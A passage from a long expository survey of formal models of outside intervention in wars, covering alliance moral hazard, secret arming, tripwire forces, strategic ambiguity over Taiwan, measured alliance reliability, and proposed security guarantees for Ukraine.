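The historical cases are suggestive but leave room for other explanations. Battiston and colleagues contrast Saudi Arabia, which has had large oil reserves, American protection and relatively little conflict, with Sudan, where the discovery of oil in the 1970s helped to bring on a long civil war. Sudan and South Sudan together have about 5 billion barrels of proven reserves, compared with 102 billion in Kuwait. On this account, Sudan's oil was enough to fight over but too little to attract a protector. But Sudan was also divided by religion and language, and had poor relations with Washington. The United States did defend Kuwait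 in 1990, as the model predicts for such a valuable resource, but the prospect of intervention had not deterred Iraq from invading. Their extension of the model, in which war costs can be private information, could allow for this kind of failure of deterrence.

An outside power can also profit without taking sides. *Great Power Intervention and War* (Wolford 2022) models a great power that may intervene to extract concessions from whichever side wins, which works like a tax on victory. If the great power would take a fifth of the prize from the winner in the original running example, the challenger's war payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.46 and the target's from 0.2 to 0.14. The bargaining range therefore widens from 0.60–0.80 to 0.46–0.86, and a challenger that already holds half the prize no longer gains by fighting.

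In Wolford's model, this threat discourages a declining state from attacking while it is still strong, and it lets a rising state make promises that would otherwise not be believable. The threat has a similar effect on the two gunslingers. When the challenger won with probability 0.8 by striking first and 0.6 if the target struck first, no division could keep both from striking. If the winner would lose a fifth of the prize to a great power, any division that gave the challenger between 0.54 and 0.78 would keep both from striking.

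### Disputants that bargain for an audience

If outside powers choose whom to help, disputants have a reason to try to attract their support. A state may want to look restrained so that others will support it, or at least not oppose it, but looking restrained can make its enemy doubt that it will fight. Wolford (2020), in *War and diplomacy on the world stage*, modelled this trade-off. One disputant knows how willing it is to fight, but its enemy does not. By showing restraint to a potential supporter, that disputant can avoid diplomatic opposition, which would raise its costs of war.

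The effect depends on how much the outside power's opposition would raise the costs of war. If the increase would be modest, the threat of opposition discourages risky bluffing, since a state that only pretends to be ready for war has more to lose. If the increase would be substantial, a state that is willing to fight may hide this to keep its supporter, giving up the chance to send a signal its enemy would believe, such as a large mobilisation. The enemy, still unsure, may then press too hard and cause a war. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* also predicts that war is more likely when third parties believe the informed state is generally restrained. An outside power that rewards moderation may therefore lower the costs of war for the state it supports while making war more likely.

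*Fighting to Be Friends* (Yoder and Cohen 2025) studies states that want an ally but do not yet have one. A powerful patron is considering an alliance but worries that the new partner would take its money and weapons and then desert it, so it first watches how the prospective ally bargains with another party. If that party is the patron's rival, the prospective ally can show it is reliable by refusing offers it would otherwise accept.

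When the alliance is valuable enough, this incentive can eliminate the bargaining range. In the running example, the target would normally concede up to 0.8. If fighting would also win it an alliance worth 0.25, it would concede no more than 0.55, while the challenger would still insist on at least 0.6. The two disputants could know everything about each other and still fight, because the patron's uncertainty is what matters. Yoder and Cohen's main case is China's entry into the Korean War, which Mao used partly to convince Stalin that China was a reliable ally. They accept that the American advance towards the Chinese border was also a motive.

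The incentive reverses when the target's opponent is already the patron's client. Refusing a demand would then hurt the target's chances of an alliance with the patron, so it concedes more than it otherwise would. If settling would win the target an alliance worth 0.25, it would prefer any settlement to war, even one that gave up the whole prize.

Yoder and Cohen's example is Australia's treatment of Japan after the Second World War. Australian leaders saw Japan as their main threat and wanted it to stay disarmed, while the United States was rebuilding it as a barrier to communism. In January 1951 John Foster Dulles, who was negotiating for President Truman, wrote that the United States should not commit itself to a Pacific pact unless the other members accepted the kind of peace it wanted with Japan, a condition the Australian foreign ministry understood. Australia signed both the ANZUS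 alliance with the United States and New Zealand and a generous peace treaty with Japan within a few days in 1951. The treaty placed few binding limits on Japanese rearmament.

The documents show clearly that the American offer was conditional and that Australian officials knew it, but less clearly how much the concession changed American minds. Australia had a new and strongly anti-communist government, and the American ambassador was already praising its sincerity in March 1950, more than a year before the treaty. Yoder and Cohen argue only that Australia took a softer line than it would have without an alliance to win, not that Australia and Japan would otherwise have gone to war.

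## Models in which expected help leads to more risk-taking

Australia softened its position to win an ally, but a state that already has an ally may harden its position, because the ally would bear part of the burden of a war. Economists call this moral hazard, and their usual example is an insured motorist who drives less carefully. Benson (2012), in *Time Consistency and Entrapment*, defines it as an incentive problem in which an actor becomes more aggressive because it does not face the risks of its own actions.

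### Wars that someone else pays for

Suppose the challenger in the running example demands 0.75. The target keeps 0.25 if it concedes and expects 0.20 from fighting alone, so it concedes. If an ally would bear 0.08 of the target's war costs, fighting is worth 0.28 to the target, so it resists. But the ally loses 0.08, so together they expect 0.20 from the war, less than the 0.25 they would have had if the target had conceded. A target with a stronger army would also resist more often, but it would still bear all of its war costs itself.

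Moral hazard differs from a simple rise in the target's war payoff because it creates this waste. The waste does not explain why war breaks out, since a challenger that knew about the payment could lower its demand to 0.72, much as challengers do in the neutrality result. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) write in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that Rauchhaus made this objection to studies that blamed moral hazard for wars. A model in which moral hazard causes war has to limit the challenger's ability to adjust, for example by fixing the size of its demand or hiding the risky action from it.

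### An alliance that deters and emboldens

Smith published a model in 1995 in which an alliance affects both the challenger and the target. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, sets out the game in four steps:

1. The target and the outside power decide whether to form an alliance.
2. The challenger decides whether to attack.
3. The target resists or gives in.
4. If the target resists, the outside power joins or stays out.

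The challenger gets the whole prize if the target gives in. Each country's war cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and in the example below only that country knows it. The alliance makes help more likely because an outside power that abandons an ally incurs an "honour cost".

Suppose the challenger would win with probability 0.5 against the target alone and 0.1 against the target and the outside power together. The outside power values the target's survival at 1, so without an alliance it joins if its war cost is below 0.4. With an alliance, an honour cost of 0.4 raises that limit to 0.8. The table compares this challenger with the stronger one from the running example, which wins with probability 0.7 against the target alone and 0.4 against both.

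| | Weaker challenger, no alliance | Weaker challenger, alliance | Stronger challenger, no alliance | Stronger challenger, alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power joins if the target resists | 40% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Target resists if attacked | 66% | 82% | 39% | 51% |
| Challenger attacks | 86% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| War | 56% | 33% | 39% | 51% |

The alliance emboldens the target in both cases. It also deters the weaker challenger, and this effect is large enough to make war less likely overall. The stronger challenger attacks whatever its cost of war, because the target will often give in, so the alliance only makes the target resist more of the attacks. The game does not allow bargaining. The stronger challenger might prefer to demand less when it faces an alliance, but it can only demand everything or do nothing.

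Long's *A Winning Proposition?* summarises Smith's results as showing that an ally's expected reliability is crucial to both whether a challenger attacks and whether the target resists. Challengers attack the alliances they consider unreliable, so those alliances are not representative of alliances in general.

Many scholars have concluded that alliances prevent some disputes but make the remaining ones more likely to escalate. Wolford, in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, objects that this assumes challengers respond to the ally's expected reliability but targets do not. If a challenger attacks because it expects the ally to stay out, a target that expects the same has little reason to be bold. In the table, attacks on an allied target are more likely to lead to war, but only because every alliance there is equally reliable.

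### Threats to punish atrocities

Moral hazard is a common objection to humanitarian intervention. Critics such as Kuperman, who studied Bosnia and Kosovo, argue that rebels who expect a rescue will start wars they could not win alone. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) assesses this argument with a model in which a government and a rebel group bargain first. If they fail to agree, the government chooses a level of atrocities, and an outside power then decides whether to intervene. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, point out that the outside power in this model can impose a sanction or enter the war as a force able to win by itself, but cannot improve the rebels' own chance of winning.

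A threat that stops atrocities also lowers the rebels' costs of war. Suppose that rebels win with probability 0.3 and suffer costs of 0.25 if they face atrocities, but win with probability 0.4 and suffer costs of 0.1 if they do not. The government's cost is 0.1 either way. The threat raises the rebels' war payoff from 0.05 to 0.30, and the range of rebel shares that both sides prefer to war moves from 0.05–0.40 to 0.30–0.50. The rebels can expect better terms, but the range is narrower, so a government that does not know exactly what they will accept may be more likely to offer too little.

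Kydd and Straus conclude that stronger commitments to end atrocities can still reduce the expected level of atrocities. The harm that critics describe is smaller if the outside power is relatively neutral and if decision makers face other negative consequences.

Neutrality matters because it makes intervention less attractive to the rebels. Suppose they expect that atrocities would bring in the outside power half the time. If intervention is worth 0.8 to them, rebellion is worth 0.425 on average, so they will refuse an offer of 0.3. If the outside power would instead impose a compromise worth 0.4, rebellion is worth only 0.225, so they will accept.

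Kydd (2017), in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, observes that tribunals can usually punish leaders only after they lose power, which gives them a reason to keep fighting. Air strikes in response to particular atrocities would impose the punishment during the war.

In Kydd's related model, if rebels receive aid regardless of the government's conduct, the government commits more atrocities to offset the aid. A "tax" on atrocities reduces them, but may prolong the war by helping the rebels. The tax is more likely to do good overall if atrocities have little effect on who wins and the rebels care little about civilian deaths, because stopping the killing then does less to encourage the rebels.

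Kydd also assumes that both sides in a civil war like to gamble, partly because cautious people rarely start rebellions they will probably lose. Such fighters undervalue compromise, so aid that makes the two sides more equal in strength tends to prolong the war. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, again finds that building a balance of power leads to more atrocities and a longer war.

### Arming in secret

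Meirowitz and colleagues add a decision before bargaining, in which rebels secretly choose whether to buy arms. The government then makes a single offer, and if the rebels reject it, war follows. Arms improve the rebels' chance of winning but also make a war more destructive. The same model can describe a dispute between two states.

Suppose arms cost 0.1. Armed rebels win with probability 0.4 in a war that leaves 0.7 of the prize intact, so fighting is worth 0.28 to them before subtracting the cost of arms. Unarmed rebels win with probability 0.1 in a war that leaves 0.8 of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.08 to them. The government can offer 0.28, which the rebels will accept whether or not they are armed, or 0.08, which only unarmed rebels will accept.

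If the government were sure the rebels had armed, it would offer 0.28, and the rebels could save 0.1 by secretly not arming. If it were sure they had not armed, it would offer 0.08, and the rebels would do better to arm and fight, which would leave them with 0.18 after paying for the arms. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, with the rebels arming 40% of the time and the government making the low offer half the time.

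At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Rebels get 0.18 on average whether or not they arm. The government keeps 0.72 if it makes the high offer. With the low offer it keeps 0.92 if the rebels are unarmed and expects 0.42 from war if they are armed, which also averages 0.72. War happens when armed rebels receive the low offer, which is 20% of the time. In general:

risk of war = cost of arms ÷ (share of the prize destroyed in a war with armed rebels + difference between armed and unarmed rebels' war payoffs)

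Here that is 0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2). The table shows how different kinds of expected intervention change the result. The combined loss is the cost of arming plus the destruction from war, averaged over all outcomes.

| Expected intervention | Rebels arm | Risk of war | Rebels' payoff | Government's payoff | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Any war destroys 0.1 less of the prize | 53% | 23% | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
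| Armed rebels' chance of winning rises by 0.05 | 44% | 19% | 0.215 | 0.685 | 0.10 |
| Unarmed rebels' chance of winning rises by 0.05 | 35% | 22% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Arms cost 0.05 | 40% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Arms cost 0.15 | 40% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Inspectors reveal the rebels' choice 25% of the time | 40% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Humanitarian aid and reconstruction make war less destructive. Armed rebels benefit from this more than unarmed ones because they are more likely to win whatever survives, so arming becomes more attractive. The government also loses less if a low offer leads to war, so the high offer is worthwhile only if the rebels are more likely to be armed than before. The government makes the low offer slightly less often, but the increase in arming outweighs this, so war becomes more likely.

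The formula in Meirowitz and colleagues' model implies that aid aimed at the most destructive wars would not avoid this problem, although they suggest at one point that it would. If the aid saved 0.1 of the prize only in wars with armed rebels, the risk of war would still rise to about 23%.

Help that only armed rebels can use, such as military advisers, reduces the risk. The rebels arm more often, but the government makes more generous offers, which has the larger effect. Improving unarmed rebels' odds by the same amount increases the risk. They have less reason to arm, but the government responds with more low offers.

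Cheaper arms also reduce the risk of war, because the government then makes the low offer only a quarter of the time. The rebels still arm at the same rate, which depends on what would make the government indifferent between its two offers. An embargo that raises the price to 0.15 makes war more likely, but one that raises it above 0.2 makes arming pointless and removes the risk.

This result depends on the government fully adjusting its offers when arms become cheaper. If it kept making the same offers, rebels would arm more and there would be more wars. Meirowitz and colleagues apply the result to Taiwan, saying that its discounted purchases of American weapons promote peace. But the model is about arms that the other side cannot see, and major American arms sales to Taiwan are public.

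Inspections reduce the risk by making it harder for unarmed rebels to pass as armed. When an inspection fails, the government can then make the high offer more often without removing the rebels' reason to arm. In the example, inspections that succeeded half the time would eliminate war. The government gains from inspections, while the rebels do no better or worse on average.

The combined loss stays at 0.10 whenever an intervention changes only the odds or the destructiveness of war. The rebels can always secure 0.28 minus the cost of arms by arming, and the government can always keep 0.72 by making the high offer. These payoffs add up to 1 minus the 0.10 cost of arms. When war becomes less destructive, the expected damage falls from 0.06 to about 0.047, but expected spending on arms rises from 0.04 to about 0.053. The intervention mainly moves 0.04 from the government to the rebels.

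Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that natural ways of carrying out the responsibility to protect, the doctrine on preventing mass atrocities that UN members endorsed in 2005, are largely self-defeating. That conclusion is too strong if the purpose is to save civilians, because the combined loss includes only the government's and the rebels' losses, and either side may care little about civilian deaths. The payoff results hold when rebels can choose any level of arms up to a limit, but for the risk of war the paper gives a general proof only in the linear case and otherwise relies on numerical examples.

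A similar problem can affect peace talks. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019), by the same four authors, finds that talks without a mediator make peace more likely at any given level of arms, but encourage so much additional arming that war becomes more common.

### Using moral hazard to deter

Benson and colleagues argue that moral hazard can prevent war. If help makes a target almost certain to fight, a challenger that wants to avoid war will leave it alone. They treat an alliance as an insurance contract between two possible targets that do not yet know which of them the challenger will threaten. Each promises the other a fixed amount of aid in a war, as some real treaties did. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses, and France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery.

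Suppose the target holds a prize worth 1 and the challenger can demand half of it. The challenger would win a war with probability 0.3 at a cost of 0.4, so it expects to lose 0.1 by fighting. The target's war cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the target knows it. Without aid, the target fights if its cost is below 0.2. Promised aid raises that limit by the amount of the aid.

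| Aid promised to the target | Target would fight if threatened | Value of a threat to the challenger | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.38 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.02 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 85% | −0.01 | 0% |

Aid of 0.60 quadruples the risk of war, but slightly more aid eliminates it. Once the promised aid is large enough, the challenger makes no threat, so the ally never has to provide the aid. Benson and colleagues call the partners' savings a deterrence surplus. When enough aid would deter the challenger from threatening either partner, the partners always agree on that much.

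The sharp drop depends partly on the challenger having only one possible demand. If the challenger could choose what to demand, it would respond to aid of 0.60 by demanding 0.30, and the risk of war would be 60%. Moral hazard could still prevent war, but deterring the challenger would take aid of about 0.77.

Sharing costs cannot deter a challenger that gains from war. If the challenger's cost were 0.2, it would expect to gain 0.1 by fighting, and it would threaten the target however much aid the ally promised. Aid of 0.30 would then only cause more wars, each costing the two partners an average of 0.15 more than a concession. The ally would bear this extra cost, so two targets in this position would not sign a treaty.

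Aid that improves the target's odds can deter the challenger. In this example, raising the target's chance of victory by more than 0.1 would make war unprofitable for the challenger. Even when deterrence is impossible, two targets can gain from a treaty if their aid improves the odds by more than it costs.

A treaty may also protect only one partner. Benson and colleagues apply this case to the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia thought even a nominal alliance would deter Germany from attacking it, but France remained at risk. France promised 1.3 million troops, and Russia promised 700,000 to 800,000, about half its fighting force. The political scientist Glenn Snyder found it puzzling that the terms as a whole favoured France, which seemed to need the alliance more.

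In the model, France never has to act on its promise because Germany leaves Russia alone. In return for this security, Russia has to promise help that France may actually use. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on Snyder's judgement that the terms favoured France, even though France promised more troops.

### Why the models disagree

In all of these models, expected help can make its recipient more willing to fight. The models differ on whether this causes more wars, mainly because they differ in what the other side knows and how it can respond.

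Benson and colleagues find that enough help with the costs of war can prevent it, while Meirowitz and colleagues find that making war less destructive always raises the risk of war. In Benson and colleagues' alliance model, the challenger knows what the ally has promised and can leave the target alone. In Meirowitz and colleagues' arming model, the government must make an offer without knowing whether the rebels are armed. If it could see their arms, the rebels would always arm and the government would always offer 0.28. There would be no war, but the combined loss would still be 0.10, all of it spent on arms. Secrecy explains the risk of war in this model but not the size of the loss.

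Kydd and Straus are more hopeful about intervention partly because the outside power in their model can punish the people who order atrocities, instead of reducing the rebels' losses from war. The rebels in their model also do not choose whether to arm. If they did, a successful threat against atrocities could encourage them to arm by making war less destructive, as reconstruction aid does.

Help is uncertain in Smith's model, whereas in the insurance model the ally always delivers the aid it promised. If both disputants thought there was only an 80% chance that the ally would deliver the 0.65 that prevented war in the earlier example, the expected aid would be 0.52. The challenger would then make its threat, and the risk of war would be 72%.

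## Why a promise to intervene is believed, and how often it is kept

An outside power that has promised to help a target has an obvious reason not to do so once war starts. It made the promise to prevent the war, and the promise has already failed to do that. Because intervention isn't automatic, the government can then reconsider.

Suppose the outside power in the running example would lose 0.2 in the fighting if it joined the war, and its help would cut the challenger's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4. A willing power, which cares about the target's share as much as the target does, would gain 0.3 from its help and end up 0.1 better off than if it had stayed out. A reluctant power cares only a third as much, so it would gain 0.1 and end up 0.1 worse off.

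Both the willing power and the reluctant one would like the challenger to believe that they would join. If the challenger makes the demand, it takes 0.8 of the prize when it expects the target to fight alone and 0.5 when it is sure help will come. Being believed is therefore worth 0.3 to the willing power and 0.1 to the reluctant one. If they lose nothing by promising, both will promise, and the challenger will learn nothing from the promise.

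### Peacetime costs and tied hands

One way to make a promise to intervene believable is to give something up for it before any war. Morrow (1994), in *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs*, modelled a crisis in which one state threatens another and a third shares the target's interest in resisting. In this model, an alliance makes the two partners better at fighting together, but they must give something up in peacetime, such as some of their freedom in foreign policy.

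In the example, an alliance that costs 0.15 to maintain is worthwhile for the willing power but not for the reluctant one, so a challenger that sees the alliance can infer that the power is willing to help. If the alliance cost only 0.05, both powers would sign and the challenger could not tell them apart. Joint planning can also change whether an ally wants to join. The reluctant power would become willing if planning lowered its cost of joining below 0.1.

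Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways to make a commitment credible. A leader who sinks costs spends money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. This shows how much the leader cares but does not make backing down more costly. A leader who ties hands incurs a cost only by backing down, usually because voters would punish the leader for breaking a public commitment. The reluctant power would rather join the war if breaking its word would cost it more than 0.1. The honour cost in Smith's model works the same way.

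Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, because serious leaders choose signals that a bluffer would not want to copy. Fearon admits that this reasoning does not seem to apply in every real case.

He also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Suppose one challenger in ten would attack whether or not it expected intervention. If the reluctant power ties its hands, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.1 by fighting the tenth time, for an average gain of 0.08. Paying 0.15 in advance would never be worthwhile for it. But tying its hands means it has to fight in one case in ten, when it would otherwise have stayed out.

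A power's reputation alone might commit it to keeping a promise, if breaking that promise would damage its other alliances. The evidence on this is mixed. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Gibler found in 2008 that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. Other states may have distrusted these leaders, but the leaders may also have been less interested in alliances.

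Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* disputes the common assumption that abandoning one ally would damage American alliances everywhere. Allies that fear a wider war more than the consequences of abandonment may welcome the decision. If Henry is right, reputation commits a power to intervene only when its other allies want it to fight.

### Troops as a tripwire

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government could commit itself to intervene by stationing very few soldiers in the place it had promised to defend. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote in 1966 that their deaths would force the United States to respond. Such a force is called a tripwire.

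Reiter and Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that forces too small to change the local balance of power do little to deter an attack. Soldiers' deaths do not always lead to a larger war. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing peacekeepers there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losses in 1993, and neither withdrawal caused a public backlash. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Surveys of how the public reacts to such deaths have given mixed results.

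An attacker that expects a response may still hope to win before it arrives. Reiter and Poast call this a fait accompli, a rapid conquest that leaves the attacker in a strong defensive position. In the running example, suppose late help would cut the challenger's chance of winning only from 0.7 to 0.65. The challenger would then expect 0.55 from war even if intervention were certain, so it would prefer fighting to its existing 0.5.

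Their best evidence comes from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, along with a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North's estimate of American troops had fallen to between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be over before the Americans could respond.

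The documents show that Stalin cared about how quickly the Americans could act as well as whether they would. But comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of the withdrawal, because the communists had also won the Chinese civil war and Stalin saw political advantages in a Korean war. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.

They also point out that the Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, and conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. This is less convincing, because the archives would also contain no plan if the garrison had made an invasion unthinkable.

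In their remaining case, a counterfactual, they argue that a large British force in Belgium before 1914 would have deterred Germany, whose war plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army was present. Belgium's neutrality would have made such a deployment politically difficult.

Reiter and Poast accept that even a large force may not deter an attacker willing to fight a long war, as North Vietnam was. A well-armed target may not need foreign troops, and in that case an outside power can strengthen deterrence by sending weapons.

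*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, defends small deployments, arguing that nationalism makes it hard for a government to back down when its soldiers are in danger. This argument is compatible with much of Reiter and Poast's case. A tripwire may make intervention more likely, but a larger force also lowers the challenger's chance of winning quickly.

### Deterring the challenger without emboldening the target

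A promise that everyone believes may embolden the target. In *Constructing International Security* (2012), Benson studies how an outside power can choose a commitment that balances deterring an attacker with restraining the target. A probabilistic commitment leaves open whether the outside power will act. A conditional commitment promises help only if stated conditions hold, for example that the target did not provoke the attack.

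To see how vagueness could work, suppose each side in the running example currently holds half the prize and the target is considering a declaration of independence. The declaration is worth 0.15 to the target but would certainly start a war, because the challenger's leaders could not survive accepting it.

| Intervention probability (r) | Challenger's payoff from an unprovoked attack | Target's payoff from declaring independence | Who gains by ending the peace? |
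|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Challenger |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Target |

Any r between one third and one half keeps both sides at peace, but this range shifts with the balance of power. If the challenger's chance of winning rose by 0.05, both with and without intervention, r would have to be between one half and two thirds, and an r of 0.4, which kept the peace before, would no longer deter an attack. If the declaration were worth more than 0.2 to the target, no value of r would restrain both sides.

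A conditional promise could still restrain both sides. If the outside power would certainly help after an unprovoked attack and never after a declaration of independence, the challenger would expect 0.30 from attacking. The target would expect 0.45 from declaring independence even if the declaration were worth 0.25 to it, so both would prefer the status quo. But the outside power must be able to tell whether the target provoked the attack. Benson therefore predicts fewer conditional commitments when important actions are hard to observe. He expects probabilistic commitments to be more common when the partners want different policies or when a powerful state protects a weak one.

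American policy on Taiwan is the best-known example of deliberate vagueness. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity* defines strategic ambiguity as a policy under which the United States neither commits to respond with force to a Chinese attack nor promises China that it will stay out. The aim is to deter China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the United States to supply Taiwan with arms and maintain its own capacity to resist coercion of the island. The president and Congress must decide on a response if Taiwan is in danger, but an article in Small Wars Journal notes that the response need not be military.

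*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* formally defends American ambiguity about whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. In its model, China is deterred as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan maintains its own defences as if the Americans would not. This can happen if neither side can put a probability on intervention and both plan for the worst. But disputants may be optimistic instead. If China assumes that the Americans will stay out and Taiwan assumes that they will come, ambiguity makes war more likely.

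Critics of vague commitments often point to July 1914, when the British foreign minister, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor guarantee support to France and Russia. *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit* (Benson, 2022) recounts that President Biden answered "yes" in 2022 when a reporter asked whether the United States would get involved militarily over Taiwan, but the White House said U.S. policy had not changed.

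Wang (2025), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity*, discusses the concern that a clear commitment would encourage unrealistic expectations and demands for independence in Taiwan. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* calls for a fresh review because the current policy dates from a time when Beijing was aligned with Washington against Moscow. Another reason for a review, as the numerical example suggests, is that deterring China takes a higher probability of intervention as China grows stronger, even if the United States still wants to restrain Taiwan.

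### How often allies keep their promises

An estimate of r from the historical record depends on which alliance obligations are counted. Two studies published in 1980 found that allies joined their partners' wars in only 27% and 23% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of these allies had never promised to fight in the war in question. Some treaties covered only certain enemies or regions, and others required only neutrality or consultation. When they counted only the obligations that a war had activated, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

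*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes the rules behind the 74.5% figure. A state kept its promise if it fought beside its partner as agreed, stayed neutral as agreed, or fought beside its partner after promising only neutrality. It broke its promise if it fought against its partner or failed to provide the military help it had promised. Some of these promises required a state only to stay out of a war, so the figure does not estimate how often a defence pact brings help.

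Storm also reviews a later study by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, which applied the same approach to a longer period and found much lower rates. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) gives the most recent estimate, which lies between the two.

| Study | Period | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
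| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41.18% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | About two-thirds |

Most of the gap comes from the years after 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain 59 cases up to 1944 and 43 from 1945 to 2003. Storm quotes a rate of 13.95%, which matches six kept promises out of the 43 later cases. If the overall rate of 50% covers all 102 cases, states kept about 76% of their promises in the earlier period, almost the same rate as Leeds and colleagues found.

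Part of the later drop comes from how researchers count. Each alliance that a war activates counts as a separate case, so the Six-Day War of 1967 accounts for six cases. The Arab League is recorded as breaking its promise in seven wars. Chiba and colleagues also find that a small number of closely related cases explains the lower reliability of multilateral alliances after 1945. But leaving out the Arab League would raise the share of promises kept in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's later cases only to about 17%.

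How often allies keep their promises also depends on what counts as help. An ally counts as having joined a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. When China shelled Taiwan's offshore islands in 1958, the United States supplied artillery and air-to-air missiles and escorted supply convoys. Taiwan kept the islands, but the case counts as a broken American promise in the data. The treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger", without specifying how.

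Storm identifies five cases that tested American promises between 1945 and 2003, and all five count as violations. Two of them come from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States had defence commitments to both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. The data leave out the only time NATO has invoked its collective defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

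### Why the tested pacts are unusual

In Smith's model, challengers attack the alliances they consider unreliable, so the alliances tested in war would be a biased sample even if every case were coded perfectly. Suppose there are 80 strong pacts, whose members would keep their promises 90% of the time, and 20 weak ones, whose members would do so 30% of the time. The average reliability is 78%. If challengers attack 5% of the strong pacts and half of the weak ones, there are 14 wars, and allies keep their promises in about 47% of them.

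The evidence fits this pattern. Wolford finds that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets in disputes. By Storm's count, war tested 53% of the defence pacts active between 1816 and 1944 but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not among the tested pacts. The low rate after 1945 may therefore mean that the more reliable alliances were better at preventing war, but we would need separate evidence to tell whether pacts prevent attacks in general.

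The record can also make allies look too reliable. It does not count a broken promise when a state abandons a treaty before a war, or when an ally's partner gives in without fighting. France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938 would not count, because no war followed.

In a particular dispute, knowing when promises fail is more useful than knowing how often they are kept on average. Leeds (2003) found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that states were more likely to break their promises if their power or how they made policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break them. These results cover 1816 to 1944, so they may not apply to the vaguer treaties that followed.

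### Security guarantees for Ukraine

Negotiations to end the war in Ukraine have raised most of these problems at once. On 19 November 2026 the American envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff met Ukrainian and European officials in Berlin. Kushner said President Trump was ready to consider guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Zadorozhnyy, Rushton and Powers (2026) report in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* that American negotiators had privately ruled out stationing troops or setting up bases in Ukraine.

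Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give, including whether to use force. The "Article 5-like" offer also leaves open which countries would respond. President Zelensky wants the commitments in writing and doubts that they would be credible without foreign troops. He also wants them to last for decades, well beyond Trump's presidency. He has good reason to worry that they won't, since Leeds found that promises often fail after a change in how a state makes policy.

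In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory in exchange for vague security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, none of which promised to fight for it. Dunina (2026) reports in *Peace Without Guarantees or Guarantees Without Peace* that political scientists warn the new guarantees could repeat that experience.

European countries may send troops to Ukraine even though the United States will not. The Coalition of the Willing, led by France, Germany and the United Kingdom, has been considering a deployment after a ceasefire. Reiter and Poast's reasoning implies that a small force would do little to deter Russia unless it could slow a Russian advance, and that weapons for Ukraine's large army might do more.

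Russia opposes foreign troops and any NATO presence in Ukraine, as Rublev and Fenin (2026) report in *Terminating Contact*. Russia has reason to object to a credible guarantee even if it does not plan another attack. In the running example, certain help is worth 0.3 of the prize to the target in any later settlement, so a challenger that accepts the guarantee gives up that much in future bargaining. Russia may therefore reject a guarantee strong enough to persuade Ukraine to sign, or accept it only in return for larger concessions now.

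The United States wants to put the guarantees in the final peace agreement, while Zelensky wants them spelled out now. In late November he said he had seen nothing on paper. On 4 December, after a meeting with Ukraine, five European countries, NATO and the European Union, Kushner said progress had been made on the guarantees that week, according to Ukrinform's *US, Ukraine, EU and NATO Declare Readiness for Talks with Russia* (2026). The teams were still preparing for multilateral negotiations.

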